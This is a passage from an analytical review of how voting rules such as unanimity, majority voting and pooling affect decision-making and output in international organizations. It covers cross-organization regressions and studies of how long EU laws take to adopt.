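For the 51 organizations that existed throughout the period, average pooling rose from 0.29 in 1975 to 0.30 in 1992 and 0.35 in 2010. Hooghe and colleagues say the rise since 1992 is about as large as the effect of changing from consensus to supermajority voting on final decisions in two of the six areas. Delegation rose faster, from 0.16 in 1975 to 0.24 in 2010.

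The averages differ a great deal between decision areas:

| Decision area | Mean pooling, 1950–2010 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.439 | 0.330 |
| Accession | 0.355 | 0.330 |
| Policy making | 0.312 | 0.250 |
| Financial compliance | 0.305 | 0.165 |
| Constitutional reform | 0.209 | 0.165 |
| Suspension | 0.137 | 0 |

States have pooled the most authority over the budget, which the organization needs for its daily work, and the least over suspension and constitutional reform, where losing a vote could deprive a state of its membership rights or change the terms on which it joined.

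Between 1975 and 2010, pooling grew mainly in budgets, suspension and financial compliance, and only slightly in policy making. Governments made it easier to fund organizations and discipline members, but the overall trend is weak evidence that they made ordinary decisions easier to pass.

Most organizations also changed little. Between 1950 and 2010, pooling rose in 37 of the 76, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Organizations with high scores mostly had them from the start. UNESCO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, have no national veto in any of the six areas. The largest exception is OTIF, an intergovernmental organization for international rail transport, whose score rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010.

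In later data on 30 organizations that existed from 1975 to 2019, pooling rose in general-purpose organizations and fell slightly in task-specific ones. Tallberg and Vikberg define general-purpose organizations, such as the EU and the African Union, as those that can take up any problem their members share, and task-specific ones, such as NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency, as those with a fixed objective.

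### Large organizations and broad ones

Hooghe and Marks tested two explanations for these differences. The first is the number of members. Each additional veto makes deadlock more likely, so large organizations have more reason to abandon unanimity. The second is policy scope, the number of subjects an organization handles. A broad mandate makes it more likely that some future decision will anger voters or an important interest group at home, which gives governments a reason to keep the veto. A broad mandate also makes the work more complicated, which makes an independent secretariat more useful. Hooghe and Marks therefore expected broad organizations to delegate more and pool less.

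They ran ordinary regressions on the 72 organizations as they stood in 2010, using a list of 25 policy areas to measure scope. Pooling and delegation both run from 0 to 1. The coefficients are standardized, so they show the change in score that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Predictor | Pooling | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members (logarithm) | +0.169 (0.040) | +0.146 (0.044) |
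| Policy scope | −0.045 (0.022) | +0.079 (0.024) |
| Average level of democracy | +0.014 (0.018) | −0.003 (0.020) |
| Dominance of the strongest member | −0.016 (0.040) | −0.121 (0.044) |
| Weighted votes or reserved seats | +0.037 (0.020) | +0.017 (0.022) |
| Variation explained | 65% | 24% |

Membership size matters most for pooling. Other things equal, an organization with three to six members typically requires unanimity in all six areas, while one with worldwide membership drops it in at least two or three. The estimate for size hardly changed when Hooghe and Marks left out weighted voting or added a variable for regional organizations.

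The evidence that broad organizations pool less authority is weaker. The coefficient is only about twice its standard error, and without the control for weighted voting it shrinks to −0.039 and is significant only at the 10% level. Broad organizations also tend to be small (the correlation between scope and size is −0.55), so the two effects are hard to separate with only 72 cases.

Causation could run the other way if organizations with majority voting attract more members. To check, Hooghe and Marks repeated the analysis using each organization's characteristics in 1950 or at its founding. Larger organizations still pooled more authority, and those with a broader scope pooled less, so later growth cannot account for the whole pattern.

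Adding a control for how differently the members vote at the United Nations did not change the results. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts that like-minded states accept majority rule more readily. Hooghe and Marks think a valid test of that prediction needs a better measure of preferences, so this result may not count against it.

OTIF has far more majority voting than the regression predicts for an organization with 47 members. Hooghe and Marks point to its task of coordinating standards for passenger and freight trains, where failing to agree does a lot of damage but being outvoted does a government little harm. The number of members and policy areas does not capture this difference.

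### Security, money and control

Blake and Payton come closer to measuring what is at stake because they classify organizations by subject. Besides the 48-point effect of a security mandate, they found that economic organizations other than banks and commodity bodies are 36 percentage points more likely to have unanimity. They attribute this to governments wanting control where the survival of the state or of the government in office is at stake.

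Banks and funds are 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted voting, and commodity organizations are 30 points more likely. These bodies cannot work without their largest lenders or producers, who can demand extra votes as a condition of joining. A single important member can also obtain a veto for everyone. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association and would have been in a permanent minority, so the others accepted unanimity to keep it in.

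However, the subject of a decision is only a rough guide to how much a government has at stake. The Economic Community of West African States keeps the national veto in almost all of its decision-making, yet its Mediation and Security Council can send peacekeepers by a two-thirds majority. Deploying troops is a serious decision, but a government may accept the risk of losing the vote if it expects the troops to go to another country.

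The same logic may explain why the IMF and the World Bank have the highest pooling scores in Hooghe and Marks's article. Their loans can destabilize governments, but mostly in the countries that borrow, not in those with enough votes to decide. Governments have a different protection in the International Civil Aviation Organization, where a state that loses a vote on a new standard has sixty days to opt out.

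Governments also weigh these risks explicitly. Before the Single European Act of 1986, which extended majority voting in the European Community, Margaret Thatcher commissioned a study of what this would mean for Britain. According to Hooghe and Marks, the study found that Britain had most to fear in social policy and the environment. It still recommended accepting the change, because it judged other countries' vetoes on market reform to be the greater danger.

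### Do democracies pool more?

There is only weak evidence that democracies generally give up control more readily than autocracies, though political scientists have often expected them to. Blake and Payton found no significant link between the founders' average level of democracy and the voting rule, and Hooghe and Marks found none between democracy and pooling.

Tallberg and Vikberg argue that these tests mixed task-specific organizations with general-purpose ones. An autocratic government knows roughly what a majority could decide in a task-specific body, but in a general-purpose body the majority might move into human rights or democracy promotion, which could threaten the government's hold on power. A democratic government has less to fear from such surprises.

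The study followed 40 organizations, 17 of them general-purpose, from 1950 to 2019 and compared each only with itself at other times. It averaged the members' scores on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy and allowed three years for a change in that average to appear in the rules. Across all 40 organizations, the link between the average democracy score and pooling was not statistically significant (coefficient 0.224, standard error 0.149).

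When the effect of democracy on pooling is split by type of organization, the coefficient is −0.142 in task-specific organizations, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 0.599 higher in general-purpose ones, for a net 0.457. In general-purpose organizations, then, a rise of 0.1 in democracy goes with a rise of about 0.05 in pooling, roughly as much as average pooling rose between 1992 and 2010. The Organization of American States fits this pattern. Many of its members became democracies in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it introduced supermajority voting on suspending members whose elected governments had been overthrown.

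Comparing each organization with itself over time rules out fixed differences between organizations, but not other changes that coincided with democratization. The difference between the two types held up well in alternative models, including ones that accounted for the end of the Cold War. Even so, Tallberg and Vikberg describe an association, because democracy was not randomly assigned to organizations.

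### Why the choice of rule complicates comparisons

Governments keep the veto where the stakes are high, which can make unanimity appear to slow decisions more than it does. Suppose easy issues take 6 months to settle and hard ones take 24 months, whatever the voting rule, and 80% of the issues under unanimity are hard, compared with 20% of those under majority voting. The average is then 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 6 = 20.4 months under unanimity and 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6 months under majority voting. A researcher who could not tell hard issues from easy ones would conclude that unanimity more than doubles the time, although the rule has no effect.

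Differences in size probably bias the comparison the other way, making majority voting look less effective than it is.

Some organizations also relax their rules because they have become slow. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, needed ratification by two thirds of its members before its regulations took effect. This became harder as membership grew beyond the traditional shipping nations. Since 1972, it has used a procedure that treats a state as having ratified unless it objects by a deadline. Comparing the organization with a small body that never needed such a reform would understate the reform's effect.

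Statistical controls can account for an organization's size, because researchers can count its members, but they are much less useful for the stakes of its decisions. A label such as "security" covers both a decision to go to war and a routine staff appointment, and governments know far more about which votes they could accept losing than any dataset records.

Comparing the same organization before and after a rule change avoids some of this, but the MIA has limited data for such comparisons. The pooling scores of more than a third of its organizations never changed between 1950 and 2010, and where pooling grew, much of the growth was outside policy making.

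This also limits what we can learn about a halt body from the record of security organizations. If those organizations are slow mainly because their members disagree about matters of survival, a halt body with majority voting might be nearly as slow.

### What written rules leave out

The MIA records what treaties, statutes and rules of procedure allow. Hooghe and Marks check whether the institutions named in those texts exist, but they don't code purely informal practices. The Organization of Islamic Cooperation suspended Egypt in 1979 without a written rule on suspension, and Hooghe and colleagues still code it as having none.

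The coders count an organization's practice only when the organization has recognized it in some way. Most members of the Universal Postal Union used to apply amendments without ratifying them, and the union's legal commentary accepts this as "tacit ratification", so the coders disregard the ratification requirement.

The Measure of International Authority does not count the habit of deciding by consensus where the rules allow a vote, which is its most serious omission for studies of decisiveness. The IMF's executive board rarely votes, for example, and the IMF would keep its high pooling score even if custom gave every member a veto.

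Like Blake and Payton, the MIA's coders treat unanimity and consensus as one category. Rodolfo Severino, a former secretary-general of ASEAN, said its members reach consensus when enough of them, perhaps six to nine, support a proposal and none objects strongly enough to block it. Such a body could be considerably faster than one that needs every member's active approval. The coders also give thresholds of 55% and 85% the same score, 0.66, because both count as supermajorities.

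Much of the bargaining also happens in bodies that the MIA does not cover. For the EU, the coders include the Council but exclude its working groups and COREPER, the committee of national ambassadors that prepares Council meetings, because both take orders from the ministers. This makes sense for measuring formal authority, but officials in these bodies can settle or stall a proposal before ministers see it.

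*The international authority database* (Zuern, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) is a second dataset that offers a partial check on results from the MIA. It scores 34 organizations from 1920 to 2013 on seven policy functions, using information on more than 200 bodies.

Hooghe and Marks defend the focus on written rules by arguing that if the rules hardly mattered, governments would not negotiate so hard over them and the rules would not follow such regular patterns. This is good evidence that governments expect to need the veto at some point. But a government might insist on a veto for one crucial vote in twenty years, and the written rule would then have little effect on the organization's usual pace.

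## Decision output compared across thirty international organizations

Researchers can test whether written voting rules affect an organization's usual pace of decision-making by counting its decisions before and after the rules change. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2022) did this for 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011, using the pooling scores from the Measure of International Authority. Most earlier research on output covered one organization at a time, usually the EU or the UN.

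The researchers drew a stratified random sample from a standard list of intergovernmental organizations and adjusted it to fit the available data. Half of the organizations are global and half regional, and the sample is also split evenly between organizations with a specific task and those with a broad mandate. For each organization, they counted the decisions of the main body in which governments decide, such as the EU Council or the General Assembly of the Organization of American States. They treated multiple ministerial councils within an organization as one body. Some bodies publish only a communiqué after each meeting, so the coders split these texts into individual decisions.

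For the UN, the researchers counted the output of the Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto, and left out the General Assembly. They also left out committee papers and secretariat reports, which do not commit the members. Including drafts as well as final texts would have counted some decisions twice.

### Growth instead of counts

The EU Council adopts several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so Sommerer and colleagues measure growth in output instead of comparing counts. Their short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with that of all earlier years. A score of 1 means no change. They use the logarithm of the number of decisions because output varies sharply from year to year.

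Judging from their description, the indices divide the natural logarithm of a year's decision count by the average logarithm of earlier years' counts. Suppose an organization makes 20 decisions a year for three years, then 40 a year for two. In year 5, the logarithm of 40 is 3.69. The three preceding years average (3.00 + 3.00 + 3.69) / 3 = 3.23, so the short-term index is 3.69 / 3.23 = 1.14. All four earlier years average 3.17, so the long-term index is 3.69 / 3.17 = 1.16.

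| Year | Decisions | Short-term index | Long-term index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 40 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

The short-term index returns to 1 once the higher output has lasted three years, while the long-term index stays above 1 for much longer. In year 8, output falls but remains above the organization's historical average, so the short-term index drops below 1 while the long-term index stays above it. The indices also diverged at the African Union, which replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002. Its output grew for several years and then leveled off, so the short-term index came back down while the long-term index kept rising.

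The logarithms make organizations of different sizes harder to compare. A body that doubles its output from 20 decisions to 40 scores 1.23, but one that doubles its output from 450 to 900 scores only 1.11.

Sommerer and colleagues also assume that rising output means an organization is reaching decisions more easily. As evidence, they cite the Security Council, which adopted more decisions in the 1990s as the great powers vetoed fewer proposals, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose output fell as its members failed to agree in the Doha Round of trade talks. They accept that some organizations might put the same policies into fewer texts, or adopt more texts to look productive.

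### Pooling, delegation and outside participation

The statistical models compare each organization with itself over time and remove the effect of events that affected all organizations in the same year. They also control for the number of members and policy areas, staff, media coverage, the share of decisions that are binding, the share of members that are democracies, how similarly the members vote at the UN, and several other features. The main models use 579 yearly observations.

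An increase in the pooling score from 0.12 to 0.37, the first and third quartiles of the sample, is associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term output index. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.26, so the effect could range from negligible to large.

A rise of 0.14 is also hard to convert into a number of decisions. If the index is a ratio of logarithms, an organization that usually makes 20 decisions a year would make about 30, but one that usually makes 450 would make about 1,060, which is hard to believe. The direction of the estimate is therefore more informative than its size, particularly for large organizations.

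Sommerer and colleagues use the EU as an illustration. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. They report that their model predicts a rise of 0.05 in the long-term index, and that the actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because multiplying the change in pooling by the main coefficient (0.561) gives a rise of only about 0.03. The rest of the predicted rise must come from something else, such as changes in other variables. The observed rise also covers only one year and could be ordinary fluctuation.

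In the short run, the level of pooling had no significant effect, and the effect of a recent increase depended on the starting point. In the year after an increase, output tended to grow if pooling was already high, as in the African Union in 2004, and to fall if consensus dominated. The estimated effect changes from negative to positive at a pooling score of about 0.36 (2.351 / 6.462), which only about a quarter of the sample exceeds. For most organizations, the model therefore predicts that a move toward majority voting will at first be accompanied by lower output.

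One possible reason is that governments often relax the rules when an organization is already in trouble, as the members of the International Maritime Organization did when ratification became too slow. But the finding is shaky, because both coefficients behind it are only about twice their standard errors. Sommerer and colleagues' example of a negative effect is also weak. It is the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991, and Sommerer and Tallberg (2016) report in an earlier conference paper, *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, that this organization made ten decisions in its entire life, at four meetings in the early 1990s, which is too few for growth rates to mean much.

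Greater delegation was associated with lower output, which Sommerer and colleagues had not expected. Raising the delegation score from 0.08 to 0.25 lowers the predicted short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. The exception was organizations that started with almost no delegation, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which made more decisions after it began building up a secretariat around 2005.

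Sommerer and colleagues tested whether governments decide less because they have handed decisions to other bodies. They split delegation into its parts and found no significant effect for delegating final decisions. Delegating agenda-setting had a negative effect in the short run, and delegating dispute settlement had one in the long run. They conclude that governments spend time and effort monitoring independent bodies. But their test doesn't fully rule out that governments decide less because other bodies decide for them, since governments may leave difficult questions to a court once they have one.

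Access for non-state actors, such as advocacy groups, companies and scientific experts, had no significant effect by itself and helped only when combined with pooling. A rise in the access score from 0.17 to 0.74 is associated with a 0.17 fall in the long-term index where pooling is lowest and a 0.24 rise where it is highest. Sommerer and colleagues reason that outside expertise is of little use if one government can veto the result. The Organization of American States widened access in 1997, but its output indices rose only after it extended majority voting in 2002, which raised its pooling score from 0.29 to 0.41.

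The same statistics fit the reverse interpretation, that majority voting helps mainly in organizations open to outsiders. When outsiders have no access, the estimated effect of pooling on the long-term index is only 0.05, far from statistically significant.

Formal access also does not reliably indicate how many groups take part. Vikberg, in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, measured participation directly in 15 bodies of eight organizations from 1975 to 2017 and found no general effect on the number of policies adopted. Output was higher where non-state actors could participate actively and their numbers were modest. Non-state actors can address the plenary at the Conference of the Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, but can only attend the WTO's Ministerial Conference.

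### How well the pooling result holds up

The long-run effect of pooling held up under many checks. Sommerer and colleagues obtained similar results after removing the UN and the EU, the Cold War years, the organizations that publish only communiqués, and the most extreme index values, and also when they used plain counts instead of logarithms.

The effect of pooling was still positive but no longer significant without the terms that control for yearly events shared across organizations. It was also not significant without the terms for individual organizations.

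The failure without organization terms is less worrying, because that model mixes changes within organizations with permanent differences between them. Organizations that pool more also tend to be larger and to deal with less sensitive subjects, so a weak result from that model is poor evidence of what happens when an organization changes its rules. The dependence on year terms is more serious. Pooling rose over the period, so without year terms, events that reduced output everywhere could have hidden its effect. That is a good reason to include the terms, but the finding then depends on how well they capture those events.

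The effect of pooling was also no longer statistically significant when Sommerer and colleagues allowed it to vary with delegation. They infer that pooling does not raise long-run output without delegation. Their example is the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, whose output fell after a 2007 reform that left it with more pooling and almost no delegation.

This result is easy to over-interpret because, in a model of this kind, the coefficient for pooling by itself describes an organization with zero delegation. Three quarters of the sample score 0.08 or higher. The same model gives pooling an effect of about 0.13 at a delegation score of 0.08 and about 0.63 at 0.25, the latter slightly more than in the main model. The interaction between pooling and delegation is not significant either, so the data don't show clearly whether delegation changes the effect of pooling. Sommerer and colleagues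 had expected pooling to work *better* where delegation was low, because an independent parliament or secretariat adds another set of preferences to the negotiations.

The effect of pooling is hard to isolate because governments usually change more than one rule at a time. More than two thirds of the reforms in the data altered at least two of pooling, delegation and access, and more than half altered all three. Pooling scores also seldom change, and an organization whose score stays the same provides no information about the effect of pooling in a model that compares each organization with itself. The 579 observations therefore contain far fewer than 579 useful comparisons.

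Other changes may have coincided with the reforms. Tallberg and Vikberg link democratization to more pooling in general-purpose organizations, and newly democratic governments might also want more joint policies. Sommerer and colleagues control for the share of democracies, which removes part of this problem. But they don't control for a general increase in willingness to cooperate, which could lead governments both to relax the voting rules and to adopt more decisions.

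The pooling score also matches the counted output only loosely, because the score covers much more than policy making. For the UN, the score reflects the General Assembly's rules as well as the Security Council's, but the output comes only from the Security Council. Such mismatches usually make a real effect harder to detect, as does the habit of deciding by consensus where the rules allow a vote. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on formal rules may explain some of their weak results.

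The data end in 2011, only two years after the Lisbon Treaty took effect. The researchers had decision counts for later years but no pooling scores. The Measure of International Authority now runs to 2019, so researchers could extend the analysis.

After these checks, there is moderate evidence that moving away from the national veto raises output over the long run, as both the spatial model and the experiments suggest. There is no reliable estimate of the size of the increase.

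### Membership size and disagreement

Sommerer and Tallberg took a simpler approach in their conference paper, which covered 20 organizations from 1980 to 2015. They used the number of members, the diversity of members' preferences and the voting rule to try to explain how many decisions each organization made per year. They classified voting rules using Blake and Payton's categories, reduced to unanimity (including consensus) or some form of majority.

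Organizations made fewer decisions when they had more members, about 11% fewer for each ten additional members. Sharp falls in output were most likely about two years after new members joined. Organizations made more decisions when their members voted alike at the UN.

The effect of shared preferences depended strongly on the voting rule. The coefficient for similar UN voting was about 3.2 under unanimity, compared with 0.8 and not statistically significant under majority rule. The gridlock interval predicts this difference for a divided membership. The difference also resembles the result in Bilbao, where unequal fallback payments reduced agreement only under unanimity. This finding has more support from other kinds of evidence than any other in the paper.

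The result for membership size was unexpected. Additional members reduced output under majority rule but were associated with slightly more decisions under unanimity. Sommerer and Tallberg suggest that a large majority coalition is difficult to organize. This explanation is unconvincing, because unanimity requires the agreement of every member.

The estimate for unanimity itself is not usable. When the model includes a separate term for each organization, it implies that unanimity organizations make about nine times as many decisions as otherwise similar majority organizations. This is probably because Blake and Payton give each organization one permanent code for its voting rule, so the model cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of the organization's other constant features. Without those terms, unanimity is associated with about 56% fewer decisions, but that version compares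 organizations with very different mandates. Sommerer and Tallberg called for data on how voting rules change over time, which the 2022 study then used.

The later study did not confirm the conference paper's two main findings. In its main models, neither the number of members nor the similarity of their UN votes had a significant effect on either index. When the models used plain counts instead of logarithms, larger membership and more diverse preferences were associated with better long-term performance. The two studies' results may differ because the later one had a larger sample or because it measured growth instead of yearly counts. Together, they provide weaker evidence that large or divided organizations produce less than the conference paper does alone.

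Sommerer and Tallberg also found that organizations with competing major powers tended to make more decisions, although such rivalry is usually expected to cause deadlock. Most of these organizations are global, however, so their higher output may be due to their reach rather than the rivalry.

### What the decisions contain

These studies count every decision equally, whatever its content. Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, examined what such decisions do by classifying 36,987 policy acts that 13 organizations with broad mandates adopted between 1980 and 2015. When three coders classified the same random sample, they agreed 81% of the time.

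In the average organization, 47% of acts were declaratory, meaning they stated a common position without setting rules or distributing resources. The share was above 65% in four organizations, including ASEAN and CARICOM. Nearly a quarter of the average organization's acts concerned its own governance, such as a decision by the Southern African Development Community to fund its new headquarters. The legally binding share of all acts fell from more than 80% in the 1980s to 52% after 2000.

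The acts differ widely, but each counts as one. For example, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda in 1994 and, in 2011, issued a statement welcoming the news that Osama bin Laden could no longer commit acts of terrorism.

Sommerer and colleagues' 2022 study cites the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization as cases where reforms were followed by higher output. The African Union's average output rose from 13 decisions a year in the 1980s to 80 in the 2010s, but its decisions are mainly non-binding. Lundgren and colleagues found that all three organizations direct an unusually large share of their acts at their own bureaucracies, so some of the growth may be internal administration as the organizations expanded. The 2022 study's statistical models control for the share of binding decisions but not for whether a decision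 deals with outside problems or internal administration.

An organization can also stay busy without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, finds that many international organizations are "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress toward their mandates. In the output studies, output is only a first step, which comes before governments comply with a decision and before the decision has any effect on the problem.

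The number of texts adopted would be an especially poor measure of a halt body's decisiveness, because the body might adopt dozens of procedural decisions in a year when its members could not agree on whether to lift or tighten the halt. The studies of output are therefore better evidence of whether majority voting helps an organization conduct its regular business than of whether it helps members reach a single major decision.

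### Responding to changing problems

Researchers can also study decisiveness by checking whether an organization shifts its attention between topics when the world changes. Lundgren and colleagues measured how the share of acts on each topic changed from year to year. The shares adjusted gradually in some organizations, while in others they barely moved for long periods and then changed abruptly. Political scientists call this second pattern punctuated equilibrium and attribute it to obstacles in decision-making.

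To measure those obstacles, the researchers ranked the 13 organizations by pooling, number of members and diversity of membership, then added up the ranks. Organizations with more obstacles tended to have more abrupt changes in their agendas (a correlation of 0.73). This extended the findings of *Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017), which covered only five organizations.

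The combined ranking does not isolate the effect of the voting rule, and some cases do not fit a simple explanation based on vetoes. The EU's agenda changes more abruptly than ASEAN's, even though the EU uses majority voting far more and ASEAN decides by consensus. The EU's larger membership may explain this, but 13 organizations are too few to separate the effect of membership size from that of the voting rule.

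In *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?*, Squatrito and colleagues (2023) compared eight organizations' decisions on armed conflicts from 1980 to 2015 with the severity of those conflicts. Severity explained the decisions better than dependence or differences in power did. A closer study of the Security Council gave the same result, so even a body where five permanent members can veto decisions tends to act more when conflicts get worse.

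This finding complicates the use of output as a measure of decisiveness. An organization may adopt more decisions because its problems have grown, even if its members agree no more easily than before. Sommerer and colleagues can account for worldwide crises with their year terms, but they have no measure of the problems facing each organization. A regional body that adopted majority voting shortly before a regional war would seem to have become more decisive. Squatrito and colleagues' approach could in principle correct for this, but they did not test the voting rule as an explanation.

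## How long EU laws take under unanimity and qualified majority voting

Researchers can follow individual EU proposals instead of counting a year's decisions. Only the Commission may formally propose a law, so each proposal has an official start date, and its end date is when the Council adopts it. The treaty article that the Commission names as the legal basis determines the voting rule. If a proposal rests on several articles with different rules, the strictest rule applies, and Golub notes that the Council cannot choose an easier one.

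The same governments decide some EU proposals by unanimity and others by qualified majority voting, so a researcher can compare the two rules without comparing two organizations. The EU also provides thousands of cases. Proposals have no overall deadline and do not lapse when a new Parliament is elected. However, governments chose which matters stayed under unanimity, so the comparison is not an experiment.

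### From no effect to a large one

The first regression study, Sloot and Verschuren's *Decision-making Speed in the European Community* (1990), found that the voting rule made no difference to speed. It examined proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986, using an ordinary regression that did not control for policy area. The regression also left out proposals that the Council had not adopted by October 1988, which makes unanimity look faster. Schulz and König suggest this omission as one explanation for the null result. That is plausible, but their sample also differs from the 1990 study's in other ways.

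Golub's 1999 study, *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, kept the pending proposals and reached a very different result. It covers only directives, which set a goal and leave each member state to write its own law to meet it. It excludes regulations, which apply directly everywhere, and decisions, which bind only those they address. The Commission proposed 1,262 directives from 1974 to 1995. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still pending. The regression uses the 1,141 that were adopted or pending.

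From 1974 to 1979, directives took 74% less time to adopt under qualified majority voting than under unanimity. Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the common view that custom gave every government a veto in those years.

The gap narrowed after Margaret Thatcher took office in Britain in 1979. In Golub's model, waiting times for proposals from that year onward were 38% longer under unanimity and 362% longer under QMV, which left QMV only 13% faster.

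The 13% estimate is less certain than it looks, because the data are compatible with either a small QMV advantage in the 1980s or a fairly large one. The model also lets the advantage change when Greece joined in 1981, when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, and when the Single European Act took effect in 1987. Golub in effect treats these changes as zero because none was statistically significant. Using the estimated changes instead would make QMV 44% faster in 1981–85 and 61% faster in 1987–93.

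Schulz and König (2000) studied 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1994, including regulations and decisions as well as directives. About 80% came under majority voting, and the European Parliament had a formal role in only 7%. The median proposal took 156 days, but 14.5% of those the Council decided took a year or more. The median rose from around 110 days for proposals made in 1984–88 to 392 days for those made in 1993.

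### From a coefficient to a waiting time

Schulz and König report a coefficient of 1.574 for majority voting. To turn it into days, one needs the model behind it, called log-logistic. In this model, the share of proposals still pending after *t* days is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (at)^b)

where *b* sets the shape of the curve and *a* sets the pace. Half of the proposals have passed when *at* equals 1, so the median time is 1/*a* days. Each feature of a proposal multiplies *a* by *e* raised to that feature's coefficient. Majority voting therefore multiplies the pace by e^1.574, or 4.83, and a proposal under unanimity takes 4.83 times as long as an otherwise similar one under majority voting. The standard error of 0.103 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.9 to 5.9.

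The model's constant, −7.030, describes a regulation or decision that the Commission proposed in 1984 under unanimity, outside the main economic policy areas and without a formal role for the Parliament. The model predicts a median of e^7.030, or about 1,130 days, for such a proposal. Under majority voting, the median is e^(7.030 − 1.574), or about 234 days. For a similar proposal on agriculture, which has a coefficient of 0.727, the medians are about 546 days under unanimity and 113 days under majority voting. The latter is close to the actual median for those years, which makes sense because much of what the Council decided then was farm policy under majority voting.

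Schulz and König's model assumes that majority voting speeds up every kind of proposal by the same multiple. They do not test whether it speeds up proposals on farm prices as much as proposals on environmental standards.

### Proposals older than 300 days

Before fitting the model, Schulz and König plotted the raw hazard rates. For proposals less than 300 days old, the chance of adoption was much higher under majority voting. After about 300 days, it was roughly the same under either rule.

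Once a proposal has waited that long, the voting rule is a poor predictor of when it will pass. The rule mainly affects how many proposals reach that point. This may be because majority voting lets proposals that only one or two governments dislike pass sooner, while deeply divisive ones move slowly under either rule.

But majority voting could also have a lasting advantage despite the equal rates, because the two groups of old proposals are different. Suppose that after 300 days only hard proposals remain under majority voting, and 15% of them pass each quarter. Under unanimity, half of the remaining proposals are easy ones with a 25% chance of passing each quarter, and half are hard ones with a 5% chance. Both groups then pass at a rate of 15%, although majority voting triples a hard proposal's chance. The raw curves are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show whether majority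 voting can break a serious deadlock.

### The dispute over method

Golub and König argued about these results for nearly a decade. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, wrote that all four earlier survival analyses of EU decision speed, two of them Golub's own, had serious flaws that made their conclusions unreliable. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, replied that Golub's claims were "plainly incorrect".

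Golub and König disagreed partly about which laws to study. Golub studied only directives, leaving out regulations and decisions because many of them are routine, such as the yearly update of farm prices. König objected that directives make up less than a fifth of EU legislation and that fisheries and trade policy hardly use them. To show that directives were not especially controversial, König counted how many proposals reached the ministers for discussion instead of passing without debate. From 1987 to 1993, these included 362 regulations and only 129 directives.

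However, König's counts partly support Golub. Over 1984–2003 as a whole, ministers discussed 23% of directives and 15% of regulations. Most contested cases were regulations because there were far more of them, but a given directive was more likely to be contested. Both samples are defensible. Schulz and König's estimate describes the Council's whole workload, much of it routine, while Golub's describes laws that were somewhat more often contentious.

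The statistical dispute was about the Cox model, the most common tool for this kind of data. In its basic form, it assumes proportional hazards, meaning that if majority voting doubles the chance of adoption in month 2, it must also double it in month 30. The raw curves clearly violate this assumption, so Schulz and König chose the log-logistic model instead. In 2007, Golub kept the Cox model but let each effect grow or shrink with the logarithm of a proposal's age. König complained that Golub gave no reason for choosing the logarithm.

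This disagreement matters less than its tone suggests. According to König's comparison of the studies, the advantage of QMV in Golub's 2007 model shrinks as a proposal gets older. So two different methods, applied to different sets of laws, both indicate that most of the benefit of QMV comes early in a proposal's life.

The voting rule can also change while a proposal is pending. For example, a directive proposed under unanimity in 1985 might have come under QMV in 1987. In a 1999 study, Golub stopped counting time for every pending proposal shortly before each new treaty took effect, and Golub criticized an early version of Schulz and König's work for ignoring such changes. Counting such a directive as a unanimity case until its adoption would tend to make unanimity look faster, so this error would not explain Schulz and König's large estimate.

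Missing controls are a more serious concern. Golub's 1999 model does not include policy area, which is closely related to the voting rule. Schulz and König include it, but not the size of the Council's backlog. Neither model includes a measure of how important or sensitive each proposal was. Golub considered adding one but decided that any ranking of, say, toy safety against life insurance would be subjective. If proposals requiring unanimity were more sensitive even within the same policy area, both studies overstate the effect of the voting rule.

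The evidence for the Thatcher effect is weaker than it first appeared. Golub's 1999 study applies the effect to every proposal from 1979 on, including those made after Thatcher left office in 1990, so the result could reflect anything else that changed around 1979. König's data on party programs place the British government at an extreme on the internal market but rarely on trade or agriculture. *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making* (Golub and Steunenberg 2007) found a smaller effect that reversed over a proposal's lifetime.

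All five studies that König compared found that QMV speeds up decisions and that involving the Parliament slows them down. The studies are not independent, since three use Golub's directives, two use data that König helped to collect, and the periods overlap. Still, the direction of the effect is the same across large differences in sample and method, at least for laws proposed before 2000. Estimates of the time QMV saves range widely, from 13% to 79%. The higher figure is Schulz and König's multiple of 4.8 expressed as a reduction.

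### The voting rule compared with other causes of delay

The two most detailed sets of estimates can be put on the same scale. Each figure below is the number by which a change multiplies the waiting time:

| Change | Schulz and König, all binding acts, 1984–94 | Golub (1999), directives, 1974–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity instead of majority voting | 4.8 | 3.9 in 1974–79, 1.15 afterwards |
| A formal role for the Parliament | 3.9 | 2.5 (cooperation), 2.7 (co-decision) |
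| Directive instead of regulation or decision | 1.8 | directives only |
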